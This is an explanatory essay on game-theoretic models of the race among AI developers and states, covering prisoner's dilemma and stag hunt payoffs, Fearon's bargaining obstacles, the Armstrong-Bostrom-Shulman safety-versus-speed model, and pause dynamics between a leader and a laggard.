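# Side payments, alliances, defection and leaks in the race to build advanced AI

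## Why rival AI developers might want a deal and fail to reach one

In an AI race, several developers try to build advanced AI, and each would gain by being first and can speed up by taking less care. Most of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Some aim to go further and build superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. The race is dangerous because unsafe AI could cause a disaster that harms all the developers, not only the one that caused it. They therefore all have some reason to agree to slow down and take more care.

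Whether rival developers can reach and keep such an agreement is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players here are "projects", meaning any company, state or joint body trying to build advanced AI.

### The projects and what they hope to gain

In late 2026 the leading US projects are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the best-known Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot AI. The US and Chinese governments are players too, although neither builds the leading models. The US government decides which advanced chips may go to China, and both governments regulate their own companies and promote the use of AI at home.

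The companies want revenue and have together staked hundreds of billions of dollars on getting it, as AI governance researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke (2025) note in The Wire China. They also give political reasons for racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both think a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei sketched a plan for this in a 2024 essay, summarised in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). Allied countries would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies, and states that refused would face a better-armed alliance.

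Governments hope for a larger prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a belief in Washington that the first country to reach AGI could dominate the rest. A congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI in 2024, and President Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But US officials disagree about what winning would mean. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described victory as a world that runs on American chips and software, which is a matter of market share and does not require AGI. The Chinese government's published plans focus on spreading AI through industry to boost the economy.

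### A race as a game

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. Suppose two equal projects, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Each can be careful or hurry. The winner's AI causes a disaster 10% of the time if the winner was careful and 40% of the time if it hurried. A disaster leaves both projects with nothing. If both projects make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins 90% of the time.

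Each developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance that its result is safe, times 100. If both are careful, each expects 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. If A alone hurries, A expects 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54 and B expects 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 45, 45 | 9, 54 |
| A hurries | 54, 9 | 30, 30 |

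Whatever B does, A does better by hurrying. It gets 54 instead of 45 if B doesn't hurry, and 30 instead of 9 if B does. The same holds for B, so both hurry and get 30 each, when both could have had 45. This outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Clifton (2020) notes in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that it is among the most prominent models of arms races between states.

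Clifton also splits the temptation to hurry into two parts. "Greed" is the gain from hurrying while the other side is careful, which here is 54 − 45 = 9. "Fear" is the loss from being careful while the other side hurries, which here is 30 − 9 = 21. With these numbers fear is the stronger motive, so two projects that don't want to exploit each other could still race.

The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on them. If the chance of disaster from a hurried winner rises to six in ten, hurrying alone yields 36, which is worse than the 45 from mutual care. Mutual care then becomes a Nash equilibrium alongside mutual hurry. This second game is a stag hunt, in which each player needs reassurance that the other will be careful, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma need something that punishes or prevents hurrying. Two projects that disagree about how dangerous the technology is may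 also disagree about which game they are in. The table also treats a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster, which is the extreme case of what modellers call enmity.

### Why not agree and divide the gain?

In the first table, two projects that hurry collect 60 between them, and two careful ones collect 90, so a deal to be careful would give them an extra 30 to share. Some of the chief executives of competing AI developers also called for a slower pace in September 2026. This section explains why the developers may still fail to reach a deal.

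The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight instead of settling. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be a settlement that gives each at least what it could expect from war and spares both the losses. Even if both sides expected to gain from war, that would not explain why they fought, because both would have gained more from the same result without fighting.

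Fearon's example is a dispute over $100. Either side can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. In general, let *p* be the probability that A wins, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of war as fractions of what is at stake. If neither side likes gambling, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. With costs of 0.2 each, it runs from 0.3 to 0.7 when the sides are equal and from 0.5 to 0.9 when A would win 70% of the time, so A's greater strength shifts the range in its favour but does not close it.

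The same reasoning applies to the race. Racing is worth 30 to each project, so both do better under any division of the 90 that gives each more than 30.

Fearon deliberately left out two other explanations of war: leaders who are irrational, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The second matters for AI because a company's owners would collect much of the profit from being first, while most victims of a disaster would be people outside the company. A race can therefore be worth the risk for those who run it but not for everybody else, which can explain the race without any failure of bargaining between the projects.

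### Fearon's three obstacles

Where the sides are rational and do bear the costs, Fearon finds three things that could keep them from a settlement.

The first is private information combined with a motive to mislead. Suppose each side in the $100 dispute is sure it would win. War is then worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. The race works the same way: if each project believes it would win a headlong race nine times in ten, each values racing at 54, and 54 twice over is more than 90. Ignorance alone does not explain why such beliefs survive, because the sides could compare notes. The trouble is that each gets a better deal by exaggerating. *A lab that has secretly fallen behind can hint at a breakthrough to raise the price of its restraint.*

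This obstacle looks at least as large for AI as for armies. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capability can't be counted the way planes or missiles can, and that current measurements of it are imprecise and often wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the remedy. Kreps thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's remedy also requires projects to be open while they race, which is when they have the strongest motive to mislead.

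The second obstacle is the commitment problem, in which both sides want a promise made but one of them will later gain by breaking it. For example, two labs agree not to train larger models, and each then does better by training one in secret. Signing an agreement does not change the payoffs in the table. A project that expects its rival to be careful still gets 54 by hurrying and 45 by keeping the agreement, so the agreement holds only if penalties or lost future dealings would reduce the payoff from breaking it by more than 9.

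Fearon uses this commitment problem to explain preventive war. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but it cannot bind itself, so a declining state may attack while it still can. He finds a related problem in some wars over strategic territory. Similarly, an AI developer that gives a rival technology in exchange for holding back may enable that rival to overtake it later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's account to AI and treats commitment as the more serious of the first two obstacles.

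The third obstacle is a stake that the sides cannot divide. *If the first superintelligence gives its owner lasting control, two projects cannot divide the advantage of being first.* Fearon thinks this is the weakest of the three obstacles, because most disputes have many parts and side payments can make up for an uneven split, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. The sides can even allocate an indivisible prize by lottery, as Mafia families seem to have done with construction contracts. When leaders fail to find such compromises, he suspects the cause is domestic politics more than the stake itself.

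Clifton gives a version of the lottery taken from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each, each would lose 20 by fighting, and both trust a simulator that gives the first a 60% chance of victory. War is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second, while a lottery with the same odds is worth 60 and 40. But the loser of the lottery has to give up the territory when it could still fight for it, so the countries again face a commitment problem. With AI, the loser would have to stand by while a rival built something that might dominate it permanently, and a promise to do that would be very hard to trust.

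### Pay, ally, defect, leak

Four moves recur in dealings between projects:

- A project can pay a rival to hold back, with a side payment of money, technology or a share in the outcome.
- It can ally with some projects while others stay outside, and in the closest form of alliance it merges with them.
- It can defect, breaking an agreement openly or in secret for its own gain.
- It can leak, losing knowledge to a rival without consenting to it.

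Rivals may also trade with each other or depend on each other for security. This allows linkage, in which one project bases its behavior in one area on how its rival behaves in another.

### Is there a race between the United States and China?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the US and China are not racing each other to AGI, or not yet. They say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that the top leadership has not made it a national target. The state promotes the adoption of AI across the economy, but they see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They think US companies are racing each other to AGI and invoke China when they lobby against regulation.

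Transformer's article gives more of the evidence. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards general AI. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state programme would require. Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The article also repeats a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun its own AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind much of the article, so the article should not count as independent confirmation of his view.

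This is decent evidence about Chinese policy but weaker evidence about Chinese intentions, since published plans would not reveal a secret programme. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and small budgets may partly reflect a shortage of advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues accept a qualified version of the main claim, that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that Washington's conduct is also inconsistent with an all-out race, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and now allows conditional exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

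Talk of a race can still start one. In the first table, a project loses only 9 by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but 21 if it expects its rival to hurry. A Chinese government that believes American declarations of a race therefore has a stronger reason to hurry, even if it did not want to race before. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Rendall and colleagues share the worry.

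Other critics dispute that there is a prize to win. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, objects that the AI race has no finish line, since developers keep adding capabilities and rivals quickly copy them. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* likewise argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in the technology. Fearon himself, in the volume with Kreps and Brundage, argues that even a large lead in AGI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed rival.

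If they are right, coming second is worth something. Suppose the loser of a safe race receives 40 instead of nothing, with everything else as in the first table. Two careful projects then expect 63 each, while a project that hurries against a careful rival expects about 58. Mutual care becomes a Nash equilibrium, though hurrying is still the best reply to a rival that hurries. On this view, the two governments may need reassurance more than enforcement. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do not doubt that the US companies are racing, and those companies would still have their reasons to seek a deal with one another even if Beijing had no interest in AGI.

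## The basic model of a race that trades safety for speed

Projects in the examples so far were either careful or in a hurry, but real developers can choose any amount of care in between. Their choice may depend on how many rivals they have, how much they mind losing, and what they know about each other's progress. The basic model of this choice comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several later models of AI races extend it.

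### The rules

There are *n* projects. Each project's capability is a number between 0 and μ that represents how fast the project could build advanced AI if it took no precautions. Every value in that range is equally likely, and each project's capability is independent of the others'.

Each project then picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a project down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the project with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the outcome.

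A project gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the project's enmity toward its rival. At *e* = 0 a project doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a project with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity was 1 in the earlier table of careful and hurried projects, and 0.6 in the variation in which the loser received 40 out of 100. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside enmities above 1, at which a project would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

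Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster can be any event that wipes out the technology's value equally for all the projects, even if it doesn't cause human extinction. A complete ban after a terrible accident might do this.

The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a project's score. If μ is 10, doing so seldom lets a weak project overtake a strong one. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible project can beat the strongest by taking no precautions while the strongest takes all of them. The examples below use an illustrative value of μ = 1.5, so dropping all precautions adds as much to a project's score as two-thirds of the full range of capability.

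### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the first case, no project knows any project's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew their funding and staff but not how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work.

Since the projects all know the same things, we look for an equilibrium in which they all pick the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. We then consider what happens if one project cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

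The cut lets the project win races that its best rival would otherwise have won by less than ε. This happens with probability ε/μ, however many rivals there are. In each of those races the project gets *s* instead of (1 − *e*)*s*, an improvement of *es*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × *es*/μ.

The cut also makes the project's AI less safe in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*.

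In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so *es*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

With two projects, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1.5, the safety level is 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%. If both projects were fully safe, a project that cut its safety level by 0.01 would gain about 0.0067 and lose 0.005, so it would make the cut. If both were at 0.5, it would gain only about 0.0033 from the same cut and still lose 0.005, so it would do better to raise its safety level. At 0.75 the gain and the loss are both 0.005, so the projects settle there.

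The projects therefore keep safety well above zero, even with the greatest enmity the model allows. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of online reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, explains that the winner has to live with the result, so a project that spends nothing on safety would gain nothing by winning. Both projects still do worse by racing, since each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both were fully safe.

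### When projects know their own capability

Now suppose each project knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. It can adjust its safety level to its own strength. Armstrong and colleagues find the equilibrium by the same balancing of gain and cost:

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

When two projects have an enmity of 1, each picks a safety level equal to half its capability, *x*. With μ = 1.5, the most capable project possible picks 0.75, a middling one picks 0.375, and the least capable takes almost no precautions. A weak project rarely wins, so it loses little by making those wins more dangerous.

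The more capable project still wins, because its score is higher even after it has paid for more safety. The better of two projects has an average capability of 1, so its average safety level is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. For any number of projects, the risk is

1 − *n*μ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if μ is less than *en* − *e* + 1, and

(*en* − *e* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup>/[(*n* + 1)μ<sup>*n*</sup>] otherwise.

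### When every capability is public

If everyone knows every project's capability, only the gap between the leader and the next project matters. Armstrong and colleagues write this gap as Δ.

Suppose the gap is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader picks 0.8, the laggard can win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning is then worth almost 0.5 to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4, so the laggard overtakes. If the leader picks 0.6, the laggard has to go below 0.3 to win, which makes winning worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.3, so the laggard no longer gains by overtaking.

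In general, the laggard stays behind if *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. The leader takes as much care as it can without being overtaken, so

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, get the same formula from a more general model when they remove luck. They also give the laggard's choice of safety level, which is (1 − *e*) times the leader's. In the example that is 0.3, which gives the laggard the same score as the leader. The laggard doesn't win, but its matching score keeps the leader from taking more care.

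Averaging over all the gaps that could arise gives the risk of disaster:

1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ is less than *e*, and

1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/[*e*(*n* + 1)μ<sup>*n*</sup>] otherwise.

For two projects with an enmity of 1 and μ = 1.5, this is 1 − 0.5 + 0.0185, or about 52%. The formulas give the following risks of disaster at μ = 1.5.

| Projects and enmity | No project knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every capability is public |
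|---|---|---|---|
| Two projects, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two projects, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Three projects, *e* = 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 63% |

### Why lower enmity helps

Halving the enmity between two projects lowers the risk in every column. A project cuts corners to win when its rival would otherwise have won safely, and it gains less from doing so if it minds the rival's victory less. When neither project knows its own or its rival's capability and μ = 1.5, they are completely safe at any enmity up to 0.75, so they can avoid a dangerous race despite some enmity.

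Emery-Xu and colleagues say enmity can come from an existing rivalry or from how much power the technology gives the winner. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet, because losing would do them little harm.

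Building trust, one of the remedies Armstrong and colleagues suggest, works mainly on the first source. It may do little for a project that likes its rival but expects the winner to dominate everyone else. Such a project needs some limit on what the winner can do or keep. Bova and colleagues show that a promise to give away part of the winnings can have the same effect in the model as lower enmity. Critics who say the AI race has no finish line are also, in effect, claiming that enmity should be low.

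### Why merging usually helps

Going from three projects to two, with an enmity of 1, halves the risk when nobody knows any project's capability and lowers it by more than ten percentage points in the other two cases. With fewer rivals, each project is more likely to win anyway, so it has more to lose by making its own AI dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leader can also take more care without losing its lead, because the average gap between the top two projects, μ/(*n* + 1), grows from 0.375 with three projects to 0.5 with two.

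In the first case, the number of projects and their enmity affect the danger only through their product, *en*, so three projects with an enmity of two-thirds are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. A new project entering the race can therefore offset much of the safety gained by building trust.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors. But their calculation treats a merger as the removal of one project and doesn't give the merged project the combined strength of its parts. If it did, the effect when capabilities are public would depend on who merged. A merger between the leader and the runner-up would widen the gap, while one between two trailing projects might bring them close enough to the leader to make the race more dangerous. A merger that makes the world safer may also leave its members worse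 off.

Extra projects lower the risk in one case, when each project knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two projects to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. At μ = 1.5, the same change raises it from 33% to 58%.

Adding rivals has two opposing effects on risk. It makes a project of any given capability less careful, unless the project is strong enough to remain fully safe. But only weak projects take risks, and the best of five projects is much less likely to be weak. In this example the second effect outweighs the first once μ passes about 3.8, and by then the risk is only about 5% with either number of projects. This is a poor argument for having more AI developers. Armstrong and colleagues say that splitting projects up would be useful only in very specific situations, and the new projects would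 somehow have to be unaware of each other's capabilities.

### Why more knowledge can hurt

The most surprising result is that the race is safest when no project knows any project's capability, including its own. With two projects and an enmity of 1, the risk doubles from 25% to 50% when each project learns its own capability.

In the model, learning its own capability never makes a project more careful, whatever the number of projects or their enmity. A weak project becomes less careful when it learns that it is weak. A strong project has more to lose, since it will probably win, but its weaker rivals have cut their precautions and moved their scores closer to its own, so any extra care is more likely to make it lose the race. In the example, even the most capable project possible picks 0.75, the same level that every project picked when it didn't know its own capability, and all the others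 pick less.

The model's claim about weak projects has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a different race game, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This fits the idea that a project that is behind has less to lose by taking risks, but the experiment didn't test whether players would have chosen more safely if they had known less.

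Making all capabilities public reduces risk when it reveals a large gap, because the leader can then take full precautions without fear of being overtaken, but increases risk when it reveals a close race. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1.5, the leader is fully safe in about 44% of public races, and the overall risk is slightly lower than when each project knows only its own capability. At μ = 5, public races are riskier, with a risk of about 10% compared with 3% for private ones. This is because a private race is then dangerous only if every project is weak, which is rare, while a public race is dangerous whenever the top two are close.

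Emery-Xu and colleagues later found that luck also affects whether public or private knowledge is safer, and that public knowledge is safer when a small lead does not decide who wins.

Even without that correction, the result is a weak argument for secrecy in general, because it concerns only knowledge of capability. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treats openness about safety methods and goals as plausibly good, but warns that sharing code, scientific findings and possibly information about capability could make the race closer. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and an agreement to be careful could do more good than ignorance of capability does.

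### What the model leaves out

The 2016 journal version of *Racing to the precipice* makes its practical lessons conditional on the results holding in more realistic models. Several features missing from the basic model affect whether rivals could strike a deal.

The projects can't pay each other or make binding promises. In the earlier public race, with a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader gets 0.6 and the laggard 0.3. If both agreed to be fully safe, the leader would get 1 and the laggard 0.5, so both would gain. But the commitment problem arises again, because once the leader was fully safe, the laggard could break the agreement, win with a safety level just under 0.7, and get almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. If the enmity were 1, the laggard would get nothing from the agreement and would have no reason to sign it without a side payment.

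The model also has no coalitions, so projects can't coordinate against an outsider, and it represents a merger only as a smaller *n*. Every project has the same enmity towards every other, so the model can't represent a US company that minds a Chinese company's victory much more than another US company's, or a race in which one side hates losing more than the other does.

The model also leaves out time. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that projects might reach the equilibrium by gradually cutting safety in response to each other, but they model only the equilibrium itself. No project can slow down to see whether its rival does the same, or speed up to punish a rival that didn't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. They find that at intermediate levels of danger, both racing and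 pacing (holding AI capability to a speed that safety work can match) can be equilibria. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Not knowing a rival's capabilities can therefore make a one-off race safer but may hinder cooperation in a longer one.

A more basic doubt is whether safety slows a project down. In comments included in *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage argues that the model is probably too simple to fit reality well and is mainly useful for prompting richer ones. Customers may reward responsible companies, and AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. Where that is true, a project can improve both its safety and its position in the race, so the model applies only to precautions that slow a project down.

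Finally, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality a project might cause one with a dangerous test and never finish first. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that the overall safety level is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. Each project then takes less care, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to a rival that wins. When nobody knows any capability and luck plays no part, the safety level of two projects becomes

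*s* = μ[*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*)]/(2*e*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1,

where *w* is the weight on the winner's safety. With μ = 1.5 and an enmity of 1, giving the winner and the loser equal weight halves the safety level from 0.75 to 0.375. The risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%.

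## Leaders, laggards and unequal stakes

In the basic model, every project has the same enmity toward its rivals, and a disaster is no worse than losing to a hated rival. In reality, a company with a comfortable lead, a start-up running out of money and a government that fears domination all stand to gain and lose different things. These differences affect whether a deal is possible and which side will resist it.

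### How payoffs change the game

In the first table of careful and hurried projects, the prize was worth 100 and a disaster left both projects with nothing. Suppose a disaster instead costs each project 100, because it would also destroy things they already have. If A alone hurries, there is a 37% chance of disaster, so A's payoff falls from 54 to 54 − 37 = 17. The other payoffs change in the same way:

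| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 35, 35 | −28, 17 |
| A hurries | 17, −28 | −10, −10 |

This is a stag hunt, so an agreement needs trust but no penalties. With these numbers, each project should be careful if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to be careful. Inspections or public commitments could be enough to give both projects that much confidence.

Now go back to the original payoffs, but suppose that two hurried projects together make a disaster 90% likely, perhaps because neither has time to catch the other's mistakes. Each then gets only 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5 if both hurry:

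| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 45, 45 | 9, 54 |
| A hurries | 54, 9 | 5, 5 |

Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each project wants to hurry if the other is careful, but would rather be careful if its rival is already hurrying. When each side makes a definite choice, the only two stable outcomes have one project hurrying while the other gives way. A project can therefore gain by convincing its rival that it cannot slow down, but if both do this, both hurry, which is the worst outcome for each. An agreement to be careful also needs penalties here, because each side would gain 9 by breaking it.

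Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), written for RAND, a US policy research institute, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

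The result for repeated play is surprising because fear of future punishment is the textbook reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But future punishment is a weak deterrent if one breakthrough could end the contest.

Other writers hope that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation is supposed to. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also by a RAND researcher, objects that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons.

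### When one side has more to lose

The two projects may not be playing the same game. Suppose a disaster costs A 100, but B has nothing to lose beyond the prize:

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 35, 45 | −28, 54 |
| A hurries | 17, 9 | −10, 30 |

B hurries whatever A does, and A's best reply is to hurry too. Reassurance from A wouldn't change this, because B isn't hurrying out of fear. B would stay careful only if it gained more than 9 by doing so or lost more than 9 by hurrying. A gains 45 if both are careful instead of hurrying, so it could pay B well over 9 and still come out ahead, as long as it could check that B was keeping to the deal.

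Greater fear of disaster makes A easier to exploit if B knows about it. If A would lose more than 700 in a disaster, A will be careful even when B hurries. B can then take a 90% chance of winning without worrying that A will speed up in response.

In this example, a project's choices depend on how large its loss from a disaster would be relative to the prize for winning. The project is in a prisoner's dilemma if the loss is less than a third of the prize, and in a stag hunt if the loss is between a third of the prize and seven times the prize. Tripling the prize therefore has the same effect on the project's choices as cutting the loss by two-thirds. This may be why a firm that expects a normal commercial return and one that expects to dominate the world economy respond differently to the same warning.

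The harm from losing the race matters too. Suppose each project loses 100 in a disaster, as in the stag hunt, but now loses 60 if its rival wins safely. Hurrying against a careful rival then yields 11.6, compared with 8 for being careful, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Fear of disaster can make an agreement hold without penalties, but enough fear of losing can undo this. A project also has to guess its rival's payoffs, so it may not know which of these games it is in.

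### When a state gains from a halt

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning to ask when a halt to superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until it can be built safely.

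In the model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins causes none. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *W* therefore plays the same role as enmity. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be much greater than 1.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

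*P* = 1/[1 + exp(−Δ/σ)],

where Δ is the gap in capability and σ measures how uncertain the contest is. Racing against a rival that pauses gives a state a boost of *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, where *s* is the safety level of a racing state, here 0.85. The boost raises its odds of winning by a factor of exp(*B*). With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's chance of winning rises from 88% to 97% if it races while the laggard pauses. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance rises from 12% to 38%.

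Suppose *W* = 1 and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, so *C* = 2. The payoffs are then as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

Whatever the other does, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing. The leader would probably win anyway, and racing would mostly make its victory more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues call the result, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, "subversion". By refusing to pause, the laggard gains only 0.09 and lowers the leader's payoff by 0.37.

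More generally, let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state will join a rival's pause if

*C* ≥ *W*[1 − exp(−*B*)]*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1,

and it will pause even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ *sW*[exp(*B*) − 1]*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Since *q* is larger for the laggard, the laggard has to fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the two conditions give these results:

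| Leader's chance if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

When the states are level, a mutual pause is possible once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but it depends on trust until *C* reaches 8.9. When the leader is far ahead, a mutual pause becomes possible only at a higher *C*, but it doesn't depend on trust, because the leader will pause anyway and the laggard prefers to follow.

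A pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, level states can sustain a pause once *C* reaches about 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has almost the same effect. σ measures how much a lead, or a decision to race, determines who wins. Roussel and colleagues interpret a higher σ as more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so in the formulas somebody always builds it.

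For the same reason, the "moratorium" in the model isn't a permanent ban. When both states pause, one of them still wins safely, usually the leader, which is why the leader likes the pause so much. A permanent ban would take the prize away from both states, and a pause that let the laggard catch up would shrink the leader's advantage, so the model can't show that the leader would benefit from either.

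The result also depends on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often nearer 5%. At a 5% risk, level states need a *C* of about 2.9 instead of 1.6 to sustain a pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states' perception of *C* is rising. They cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up, starting with the UK in November 2023. These are real signs of concern, but a government gives up little by opening an institute, so doing so is weak evidence that it would give up a lead in AI or, if it is behind, its chance to catch up.

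### When catching up makes the race safer

In the basic model with public capabilities, a smaller gap between leader and laggard always makes the leader less careful. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a smaller gap can make the leader more careful when enmity is high.

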